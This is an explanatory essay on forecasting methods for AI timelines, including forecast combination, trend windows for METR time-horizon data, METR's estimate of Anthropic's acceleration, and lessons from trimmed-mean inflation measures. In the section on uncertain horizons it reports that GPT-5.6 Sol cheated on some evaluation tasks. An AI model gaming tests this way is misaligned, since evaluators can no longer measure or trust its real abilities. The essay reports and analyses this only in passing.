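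Suppose one method forecasts the automated coder in 12 months and another in 36, each with a standard deviation of 12 months. With equal weights, mixing the two distributions and averaging the two dates both give a central estimate of 24 months, but the spreads differ. The mixture's variance is the average variance within the methods plus the variance between them, 144 + 144 = 288, so its standard deviation is about 17 months. It would be 12 months if both methods had the same central estimate. The average of the two dates would have a standard deviation of only 12/√2 ≈ 8.5 months if the methods' errors were independent.

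A mixture suits a forecaster who thinks one of the methods is roughly right but doesn't know which, while averaging is better for one who thinks each method's estimate differs from the truth by an independent error, because those errors partly cancel. Each of the project's methods could fail entirely, so a mixture is the more cautious choice. It also produces a wide forecast when the methods disagree widely.

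### Bates and Granger's weights

For averages, there is a formula for the best weights. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, derived it for two forecasts of the same quantity, neither of which is systematically too high or too low. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of their errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the first forecast should get the weight

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

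and the second should get 1 − w. Take one method with typical errors of 6 months and another with errors of 12. If the errors are uncorrelated, w = 144/(36 + 144) = 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, then ρσ₁σ₂ = 36 and w = (144 − 36)/(180 − 72) = 1.0.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.4 months | 6.7 months |
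| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 5.4 months | 8.6 months |

If two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, adding the worse forecast improves the result even when its errors are twice as large, because they sometimes cancel the errors of the better one. The worse forecast adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.5 for errors of 6 and 12.

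At a correlation of 0.8, the worse forecast gets a weight of −0.33. The weight is negative because when the better forecast is a month too late, the worse one is on average 1.6 months too late. So if the worse forecast gives a later date than the better one, the true date is probably earlier than both.

A forecaster who uses negative weights needs to know the correlation precisely. If the true correlation is 0 but the forecaster believes it is 0.8 and so uses a weight of 1.33, the typical error rises from 5.4 months to 8.9.

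### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters don't know σ₁, σ₂ or ρ and have to estimate them from past errors. Economists have repeatedly found that forecasts combined using these estimates are no more accurate than a simple average, and often less accurate. Clemen (1989), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that combining forecasts substantially improves accuracy and that simple methods often work about as well as complex ones. Armstrong (2001), in a chapter also called *Combining Forecasts*, compared 30 studies and found that equally weighted combinations had errors 12.5% smaller on average than those of the individual forecasts.

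*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable, and on average they did worse than a simple forecast from past growth alone. Combinations often did better than that forecast, and the most successful ones, such as the plain mean, responded least to how well each predictor had done recently. Stock and Watson named this pattern the "forecast combination puzzle".

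Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to errors in the estimated weights. If two forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 12 months, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best weight on the first is 0.68. This gives a mean squared error of 87.1, compared with 91 for equal weights. Even a forecaster who knew the best weights would therefore reduce the mean squared error by only about 4%.

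Estimating the optimal weights adds more error than using equal weights does, unless the record of past forecasts is long. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the weight by regression from n past pairs of forecasts raises the mean squared error by a fraction 1/(n − 2) on average. With 10 past pairs the increase is 12.5%, so the estimated weights do worse than equal ones. They start to do better at 25 pairs. When one forecast is much better than the other, as in the example with 6 and 12 months and no correlation, equal weights are a much worse choice, and 4 past pairs are enough for estimated weights to do better.

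Those studies come from economics and business forecasting, but the explanation applies even more strongly to forecasts of the automated coder. No method has a resolved forecast of it, so nobody can estimate weights from past errors. The AI Futures Project bases its weights on argument instead, so they have no sampling error, but their quality depends on the forecasters' reasons. Equal weights are a sensible default only if the methods are of roughly similar quality. A forecaster who thinks the revenue method is far worse than the others has good reason to give it less weight.

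The weights matter little when the methods agree. If the forecasts based on uplift, time horizon and revenue are 14, 16 and 18 months, weights of 50%, 25% and 25% give an average of 15.5 months, and equal weights give 16. If the forecasts were instead 14, 30 and 60 months, the two averages would be 29.5 and 34.7 months.

### What agreement among the three methods is worth

In August, all three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, so he made his forecast slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project reports that the forecasters did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs, except for Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. They acknowledge that they may still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

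Agreement between forecasts is good evidence only if the methods could easily have disagreed. Three forecasts with independent errors of 12 months would typically span about 20 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts would typically span only about 9 months, although each is just as inaccurate. Averaging the three forecasts would give a typical error of 6.9 months if their errors are independent, but 11.2 months if the correlation is 0.8, which is hardly better than a single forecast.

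The project's three methods share several inputs. They all use the same projection of effective compute, including data that the forecasters hadn't updated since December 2025. If capability grows at 80% of the assumed rate, a forecast of 15 months becomes about 19 under every method, and the methods agree as well as before. All three also use the estimate of today's uplift, from which the model calculates how much AI already speeds up its own development. Their sources overlap as well, since much of the underlying data comes from METR and Anthropic.

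The forecasts also share the forecaster's own judgment. Kokotajlo chose the horizon, uplift growth and revenue level himself, and in April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already put his median for the automated coder at mid-2028. Someone who expects a milestone in two years will find it natural to picture the revenue a company might have by then, even without doing any arithmetic.

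Kokotajlo cites a fourth method that also agrees with the others. He judges that the world is moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. At that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But any speed from 60% to 90% gives a date between March 2027 and early 2028, so this method would have seemed to agree with the others across a wide range of speed estimates.

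The agreement still deserves some weight. The invented ranges for the three thresholds gave spans of 11 to 28 months, so careless guesses could easily have produced dates more than a year apart. The dates were closer than that, which suggests that Kokotajlo's guesses are at least consistent with one another. It was reasonable for him to become slightly more confident, but treating the three methods as independent evidence would have been a serious mistake.

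Three months later, the forecasters concluded that progress was faster than they had assumed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by bringing forward their forecasts for a later milestone, an AI that can replace a company's human researchers. All of them now expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the new estimate is right, the August forecasts assumed too slow a pace of progress. All three methods share that assumption, so agreement among them could not have revealed the error.

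A better test would have a different person set the inputs for each method, without seeing the others' choices or results. The forecasters could also change each shared input in turn and report how far all the dates move together. A forecast by someone with an entirely different model of AI progress would be a stronger check than either, because even three people working separately would still use the same projection of effective compute.

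## Choosing the trend window and handling outlying readings

All three of the AI Futures Project's methods depended on an estimate of how fast AI is progressing. Forecasters get such estimates by fitting a line to past readings, so the result depends on which dates the trend window covers. Choosing a window also sets weights, because readings outside it get zero weight.

### What the window does to a forecast

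In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for the 50% time horizon over three windows. The last column below shows when models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, at each doubling time. The projections start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of 167 hours |
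|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The dates are 13 months apart, although all three windows contain the same recent models and differ only in how many of the older, slower years they include.

METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. So far, extrapolating from the longest window has underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. By May, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

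A short window has the opposite weakness, because a few readings determine the result. The slope of a fitted line is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) · yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where yᵢ is the logarithm of a reading, tᵢ is its date and t̄ is the average date. A reading's weight is therefore proportional to its distance from the average date. The oldest and newest readings count most, and one at the average date doesn't affect the slope at all. With five readings at six-month intervals, a newest reading that is one doubling too high raises the estimated growth by 0.4 doublings a year. With nine readings over twice the span, the same error raises it by only 0.13.

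A trend can depend heavily on the estimates at the ends of its window. When METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). The time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning them. METR gives no interval for the window since 2024, which is probably the least certain of the three.

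In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is only about a third of a doubling, so it doesn't change the growth rates much. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results on his website, gives newer fits that include models up to April 2026. They put the doubling time at about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023. At those rates, the horizon reaches 167 hours in January 2028 and June 2027 respectively, almost the same dates as before.

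A forecaster can give older readings less weight instead of using a hard cutoff. With a half-life of one year, a reading from two years ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. Choosing the half-life still requires judgment, but changing it from 12 months to 14 makes little difference, whereas moving a cutoff by two months can remove an influential model.

### Testing for a change of slope

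The best reason to ignore older readings is that the pace of progress has changed since then. To test this, a forecaster can fit one straight line to all the data, then fit a line that bends at some date, and compare the two. The bent line will always fit at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n),

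where n is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of values that the forecaster had to estimate. Lower is better. A bend adds two such values, its date and the new slope. With 20 readings they add 2 · ln(20) ≈ 6 to the BIC, so the bend is worth including only if it cuts the squared misses by more than 26%.

In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI used this rule for one of eight candidate curves. The others included a single straight line, several curves that accelerate steadily, and one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data only, measured its errors over the following months, then added the next reading and repeated the process. Its main forecasting distance was six months. A curve that bends to fit noise tends to do badly on this test, because the noise in later readings is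 different.

On three of the four indicators (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), a single line predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth indicator, WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the two separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. It also cautions that the three indicators cover mainly programming and mathematics, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

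Epoch AI also checked whether dropping any one reading would change which curve fit best. The same check matters for the simpler comparison of two growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ordinary straight-line fits to its published record scores give 14.2 and 6.4. But the lower figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4 from March 2023. Without it, the non-reasoning trend rises to 10.8 points a year and the ratio between the two trends falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

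GPT-4's reading may well be too high. Epoch AI gives it a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, while the version OpenAI released three months later scored only 121.9. Progress on this index sped up, but the size of the increase depends a lot on a single early score.

Choosing the date of the break after looking at the data makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the trend has not changed and someone tests ten possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one would signal a break 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

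An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the break in the ECI's trend in April 2024 and found growth about 90% faster afterwards. The first reasoning models came out five months later, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed to the faster growth. September 2024 is a safer choice because it is based on the release of those models rather than on the ECI data. It still involves some hindsight, since nobody would have split the series there if reasoning models had been a disappointment. Readings that arrive after the forecaster has fixed the date are the best confirmation of the break.

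### How uncertain the newest horizons are

The newest reading has a large weight in a fitted line, and for time horizons it is also among the least certain.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 doublings |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 doublings |
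| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on scoring | Over 4.6 doublings |

These ranges are wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Adding more long tasks narrows them. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks to 2.3 times with the new ones. But METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take people.

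The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, have a different cause. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR's estimate depends on how it scores those attempts. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The gap between the two equals 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Adding tasks wouldn't close it, because evaluators can't tell from an attempt that involved cheating whether the model could have done the task honestly. The lowest and highest figures are best read as bounds.

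With readings this uncertain, a forecast shouldn't start from the latest one. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the two ends of Claude Opus 4.6's interval puts the 167-hour horizon in July 2026 or November 2027. That 16-month spread is larger than the one from the choice of window. Starting from the trend is steadier. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, which would have grown to 7.9 hours by February 2026. From there, the 167-hour horizon arrives in September 2027 instead of June. (A line through all the readings would be better still, because it wouldn't depend on Claude Opus 4.5 alone.)

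Extrapolating from an outlying reading can produce much larger errors. *Over eight months of progress in two* started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and used the jump in Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview to estimate that Mythos Preview had a horizon of 87 hours. The upper end of METR's later interval for Mythos Preview was 55 hours.

### How much one new reading should count

Rather than accept or reject a surprising reading, a forecaster can move part of the way towards it:

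new estimate = predicted value + K · (reading − predicted value).

If an indicator's true level drifts randomly around its trend and each reading equals that level plus independent noise, the best value of K is the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. This gain depends only on q, the variance of the true drift between readings divided by the variance of the noise.

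Let p be the variance of the forecaster's error just before a reading, in units of the noise variance. The best weight on the reading is K = p/(p + 1), and using it cuts the error variance to p/(p + 1). The drift then adds q before the next reading. After many readings the two effects balance, so that p = p/(p + 1) + q. Solving this for p and substituting gives

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR measured 12 hours, 0.61 doublings above the 7.9 hours the trend predicted. The table shows how far that reading should have moved the estimate.

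| q | Gain K | Revised horizon | 167-hour date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 8.5 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 0.62 | 10.2 hours | 7 weeks |
| No noise at all | 1 | 12 hours | 11 weeks |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. If the true level typically strays from the trend by 0.2 doublings between one record model and the next, the ratio of the two variances, q, is 0.2²/0.95² ≈ 0.04, and the reading should get a weight of about 0.18. The right weight is probably somewhat higher, because METR's intervals cover the results it might get with a new set of tasks, while successive models mostly take the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too high, so this error doesn't make the newest reading less reliable than the others.

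In principle, a forecaster can estimate q from past readings. When noise dominates, a high reading is usually followed by a fall back towards the trend. Once the trend is subtracted, successive changes should have a correlation of −1/(q + 2), which is −0.49 at q = 0.04 and −0.33 at q = 1. With a dozen readings, the sampling error in this correlation is about 0.3, so the AI record is far too short to distinguish these two values of q. The forecaster therefore has to choose q by judgment, and one who uses a gain of 0.62 when 0.18 is right will overreact to every new model.

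The gain also determines the length of the trend window. With a gain of 0.18, the newest reading has 18% of the weight in the current estimate, the one before it 15%, and the one before that 12%. At 0.62, the weights are 62%, 24% and 9%, so the last three models have about 95% of the weight.

A reading should get less weight when it is noisier than usual. If the forecaster's own error is about 0.4 doublings, a reading as precise as Claude Opus 4.5's should get a weight of 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.35, and one as imprecise as Claude Opus 4.6's should get only 0.15. Weighting readings this way is usually better than deleting outliers, because even a poor reading contains some information. It is also less drastic than removing volatile components from a price index, as economists do.

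### A one-off jump or a faster trend

The filter described above revises an indicator's level but not its growth rate, and a surprising model may be evidence about either. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's in-house ECI, which was rising by 13.6 points a year. A target 30 points above the old trend line would be 26 months away at the old pace. It would be 21 months away if the 5.8-point jump was permanent but the pace was unchanged. If the pace had doubled, it would be 13 months away even without counting the jump.

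In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists both one-off and lasting explanations for Anthropic's recent fast progress. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount that it can't repeat. Claude Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. But fast progress should continue if models are learning general skills for long tasks, or if AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd concludes that one data point should barely change the best estimate of the trend.

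The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was released soon afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. That fits a one-off jump, perhaps from a larger model. But it doesn't rule out a faster trend, because a company can release a smaller, cheaper model while keeping its best work internal.

### Which models belong in the trend

METR had access to that internal work when it assessed Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Their estimate that the pace has doubled applies only to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to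 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate of the acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. A document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October 2026.

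Public models alone support a weaker conclusion. In Epoch AI's ECI table, Anthropic's record-setting models improved by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The rate since then depends on which later models go into the fit.

| Anthropic's public models since October 2025 | ECI points a year | Ratio to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
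| The same, plus Claude Fable 5 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 17.7 | 1.3 |

Without Claude Fable 5, there is hardly any acceleration. A single reading shouldn't decide whether progress accelerated, but this one was probably not a fluke, because Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of it six weeks later. A rule that admits only record scores would exclude Claude Opus 5 and lose that confirmation. thezvi grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he argues that the internal models rule out this interpretation.

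METR's own results also vary with such choices. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, a wider range than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

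The earlier baseline period matters as much as the recent one. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio even if the current pace were ordinary. On the ECI, the record score across all developers has risen by about 18 points a year since October 2025. That is 1.3 times the pace of the reasoning models released from September 2024 to August 2025, but only 1.05 times the pace from February 2024 to August 2025, because the longer baseline includes the jump when reasoning models arrived. Forecasters can avoid this problem by projecting from the current pace in points a year instead of from a ratio.

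Models are normally released some time after their training ends, so if a forecaster dates public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, recent progress will look too fast. Suppose that models gain 15 points in 12 months when dated by release. Moving only the last model's date three months earlier raises the apparent pace to 20 points a year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, although it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, the faster pace should last, and it may increase further as the models improve. But outsiders are least able to check this part of the assessment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating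 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look fast, since it was about to sell shares to the public. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's own public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to do.

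METR's assessment is the best available evidence on Anthropic's recent pace because it includes models that no public index covers. It still leaves a wide range of forecasts, since reaching the target 30 points away would take 20 months at an acceleration of 1.3 times and 9 months at 3 times. The assessment also covers only Anthropic. That is enough to forecast when the first automated coder will arrive if Anthropic is in the lead, but a forecast for the whole industry should give more weight to the acceleration of 1.4 times that METR found across all developers.

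## Whether removing volatile components improves accuracy

A noisy reading still has some influence on a forecast when its weight is low. Instead of only lowering weights, economists who study inflation often drop whole components from the price index before they judge where prices are heading. A forecaster with an AI index could likewise drop the benchmarks whose scores fluctuate most. The evidence on whether this helps comes from economics, which has more than fifty years of monthly price records.

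### Three kinds of filter

Headline inflation is the change in all consumer prices. The two main US measures are the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% target. Core inflation, the best-known measure that removes volatile components, leaves out food and energy even in months when their prices didn't move unusually.

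A trimmed mean ranks the components by price change each month, drops the highest and lowest changes, and averages the rest, so the excluded components can differ from month to month. The median is the extreme case, keeping only the middle change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publishes a trimmed mean of PCE inflation that drops the components with the lowest price changes, which make up 24% of spending, and those with the highest, which make up 31%. In February 2026 the dropped items included telephone equipment, whose prices fell at an annual rate of 50.8%, and moving and storage services, whose prices rose at a rate of 384.6%, according to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates*.

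Suppose that ten equally weighted components gain 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 23 points. Their mean is 5 and their median is 3. Dropping the lowest and highest values leaves eight gains with a mean of 3.25. The result of a core measure depends on which components it excludes. Excluding only the component that gained 23 lowers the mean to 3, while excluding only the one that gained 1 raises it to 5.4, because removing a component gives the others more weight.

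The third kind of filter keeps every component but gives the volatile ones less weight. One version makes each weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of the component's noise. Three components with noise of 1, 2 and 10 points would get weights of 79%, 20% and 1%. The noise term in the ECI has a similar effect. Another version sets the weights by how well each component has predicted future inflation.

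Trimming helps most when extreme changes are common. Rupert (2026), in *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean*, simulated price changes with more and more extreme values, measured by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. The plain average estimated the centre most precisely only when excess kurtosis was below about 0.5. In a typical month of CPI data, excess kurtosis is around 6. At that level, the trimmed mean was 2.2 times as efficient as the plain average, and the median was about 6 times as efficient.

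In March 2026, gasoline prices rose by more than 21% and pushed headline CPI inflation to an annual rate of 12.6%, while trimmed-mean inflation was 2.4%. Three months later, energy prices fell back and headline prices dropped at a rate of 4.0%, while trimmed-mean inflation was 0.6%. Either headline figure would have badly misled a forecaster who used it to predict inflation over the coming year.

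### The forecasting record in inflation data

Bryan and Cecchetti made the early case for trimming in *Measuring Core Inflation* (1994). According to *Trimmed-Mean Inflation Statistics* (Meyer and Venkatu, 2014), Bryan and Cecchetti found that the median CPI predicted inflation better than the CPI without food and energy. In a later paper with Rodney Wiggins, they looked for the symmetric trim that best matched a three-year average of inflation centred on each month. The best trim removed 18% of spending, half from each end of the distribution of price changes.

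The table gives root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, from the Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting Inflation?* (2013). Each row uses a past inflation rate as the forecast of CPI inflation over the next 12 months.

| Past rate used as the forecast | Headline CPI | Core CPI | Median CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 3.28 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Last 3 months | 2.59 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Last 12 months | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
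| Last 24 months | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.33 |

With a single month of data, the median's error is 55% smaller than the headline's. With 24 months, the advantage shrinks to 11%, and core does almost as well as the median. Averaging over time removes much of the same noise as dropping components does. Filters are therefore most useful when a forecaster must judge from the latest figure alone, since fitting a trend through two years of readings already provides most of the benefit.

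Meyer and Venkatu compared 2,500 ways of trimming the CPI, using data from 1967 to 2013 and forecasting inflation over the following three years. In the period since 1983, the best trim removed 31% from the bottom and 35% from the top, with an error of 1.08 points. About 100 others had errors within 0.1 points of that. The best trim changed from period to period, and it was never more accurate than the median by a statistically significant margin.

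*Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures* (Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith, 2025) reports the longest test, covering 1970 to 2024, including the high inflation of the 1970s and of 2021 to 2023. It compares each measure with the current trend, which is average headline inflation over the three years centred on the month in question, and with the future trend, which is inflation between 12 and 24 months ahead. The errors are again in percentage points.

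| Target | Period | Core | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 1970–2024 | 1.47 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Current trend | 2000–2024 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Future trend | 1970–2024 | 2.45 | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Future trend | 2000–2024 | 1.99 | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Core inflation does worst in every row of the table. Unfiltered headline inflation does worse still, although its figures come from a draft with data only to 2022 (Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith, 2023). Headline inflation's errors were 2.20 for the current trend and 2.93 for the future trend, compared with 1.10 and 2.12 for the trimmed mean. Trimming halved the error in estimating the current trend but reduced the error in forecasting the future trend by only 28%.

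Even the reduced error is large. The standard deviation of headline inflation since 1960 is 2.42 points, so a forecaster who knew the long-run average in advance and always predicted it would have done only slightly worse than the trimmed mean.

Like Meyer and Venkatu, Ocampo and colleagues found no single best trim. The trim that best matched the future trend removed 76% of spending in the full sample but 52% in the data since 2000, and neither was significantly better than the official measures. Trims with statistically equal records often gave different estimates for the same month. The range averaged 0.55 percentage points among trims suited to the current trend and 1.20 among those suited to the future trend, which is large relative to the central bank's 2% target.

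Averaging helped here, as it does with whole forecasts. The midpoint between the highest and lowest of the near-equal trims had an error of 0.91 for the current trend, compared with 1.08 for the best single trim. However, Ocampo and colleagues picked these trims using the same decades they tested them on, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have gained less.

### Studies that find no clear winner

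Other economists have found smaller differences between the measures, or none. Crone and colleagues (2013), in *Core Measures of Inflation as Predictors of Total Inflation*, concluded that the ranking of the measures depends on the price index and the forecast horizon. Later papers cite it for different findings. Meyer and Venkatu mention its result that the median CPI forecasts best at 24 months. Ocampo and colleagues cite it as showing that no filter improves on headline inflation in linear forecasting models. Verbrugge (2021), in *Is It Time to Reassess the Focal Role of Core PCE Inflation?*, cites it as support for core inflation.

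Dolmas and Koenig (2019), in *Two Measures of Core Inflation*, compared core inflation with trimmed-mean inflation using only the data available at each date, before later revisions. Neither was clearly better at forecasting headline PCE inflation. Dolmas and Koenig still preferred the trimmed mean because it was less biased and removed more of the temporary movement in inflation.

Verbrugge measured how closely each filter matched a five-year average of inflation from 1987 to 2017. The errors were nearly equal, at 0.39 points for core, 0.40 for the trimmed mean and 0.42 for the median. Inflation was low and steady for most of those years, so core's poor performance over the longer period seems to come largely from times of high or fast-changing inflation, when accurate forecasts matter most.

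Trimming has failed at such times too. Between March 2020 and February 2021, just before the post-pandemic surge in inflation, Ocampo and colleagues' median measure fell from 2.5% to 2.0%, and the trimmed mean hardly moved. Core inflation, the measure with the worst long-run record, rose from 1.5% to 1.8%. In their data, the trims best suited to forecasting began to rise only after inflation had peaked.

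Core and trimmed mean inflation stayed close together from 2023 until September 2025, according to Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*. They had diverged again by February 2026, when core was 3.0% and the trimmed mean 2.3%. Atkinson, who works at the Dallas Fed, attributes the gap to tariffs, the Miami Herald reports. Steep price falls usually outnumber steep rises, so the bank trims more from the top. Tariffs reversed that pattern by pushing up the prices of many goods at once, and the usual trim then removed too many of the increases. The trimmed mean had given a false signal for the same reason after the financial crisis and during the post-pandemic surge.

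Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller relied on core inflation instead. In *Monetary Policy at a Crossroads*, Waller (2026) called it "a good guide to future inflation" and warned that it had reached 3.4% by May. The disagreement mattered in practice because core inflation supported higher interest rates much more strongly than the trimmed mean did.

The Dallas Fed has since tried setting its trims on a longer stretch of data. Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie report in *Alternative Trimmed Mean PCE inflation measure better tracked price surge* that the new version outperforms the original on some criteria. A trim's performance therefore depends on the period used to choose it.

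### What a fixed exclusion list leaves out

Verbrugge's main objection to core inflation is that the excluded prices have lasting trends as well as temporary swings. The price of energy relative to core prices rose by about 50% between 1998 and 2009. Someone who left energy out over that period would have underestimated the rise in the cost of living, and waiting for energy prices to fall back would not have helped.

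The exclusion list also becomes outdated. Economists chose to exclude food and energy in the 1970s. Verbrugge removed components one at a time, each time picking the one whose removal most reduced monthly volatility, and only four of the first fifteen were on the exclusion list. Gasoline came first by a wide margin, but life insurance, financial services and air travel followed.

Such items stay in core inflation and can distort it. In late 2009 and early 2010, core PCE inflation rebounded strongly, which suggested the trend was turning up. Almost all the rebound came from the estimated price of financial services, which had followed the stock market. Other measures of the trend kept falling until late 2010.

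A trimmed mean would have dropped that item in any month when its price moved sharply. Verbrugge also finds that when core and the trimmed mean differ, core tends to move towards the trimmed mean while the trimmed mean stays where it is. For each percentage point that core is above the trimmed mean, core inflation is about 0.37 points lower in the next quarter than it would otherwise have been. In early 2026 the opposite happened, and core rose from 3.0% in February to 3.4% in May. A few months can't overturn a pattern estimated over many years, but they show that the pattern is a weak guide to any one case.

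### Whether the discarded part contains information

If the gap between core inflation and the trimmed mean helps to predict core inflation, the gap between headline inflation and a trimmed measure may help to predict headline inflation. A forecaster who switches entirely to the trimmed measure can't use that gap.

In *Improving Inflation Forecasts Using Robust Measures*, Verbrugge and Zaman (2023) added the median and a measure of skewness to a simple model that forecasts headline PCE inflation from its own past. Skewness shows whether price changes are more spread out above the middle or below it. With data from 1978 to mid-2021, the additions made forecasts significantly more accurate at horizons of a year and a half or longer. Most of the gain came from the median's information about the trend, and skewness added a little. The gains came mainly in years of low inflation and before the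 surge of 2021.

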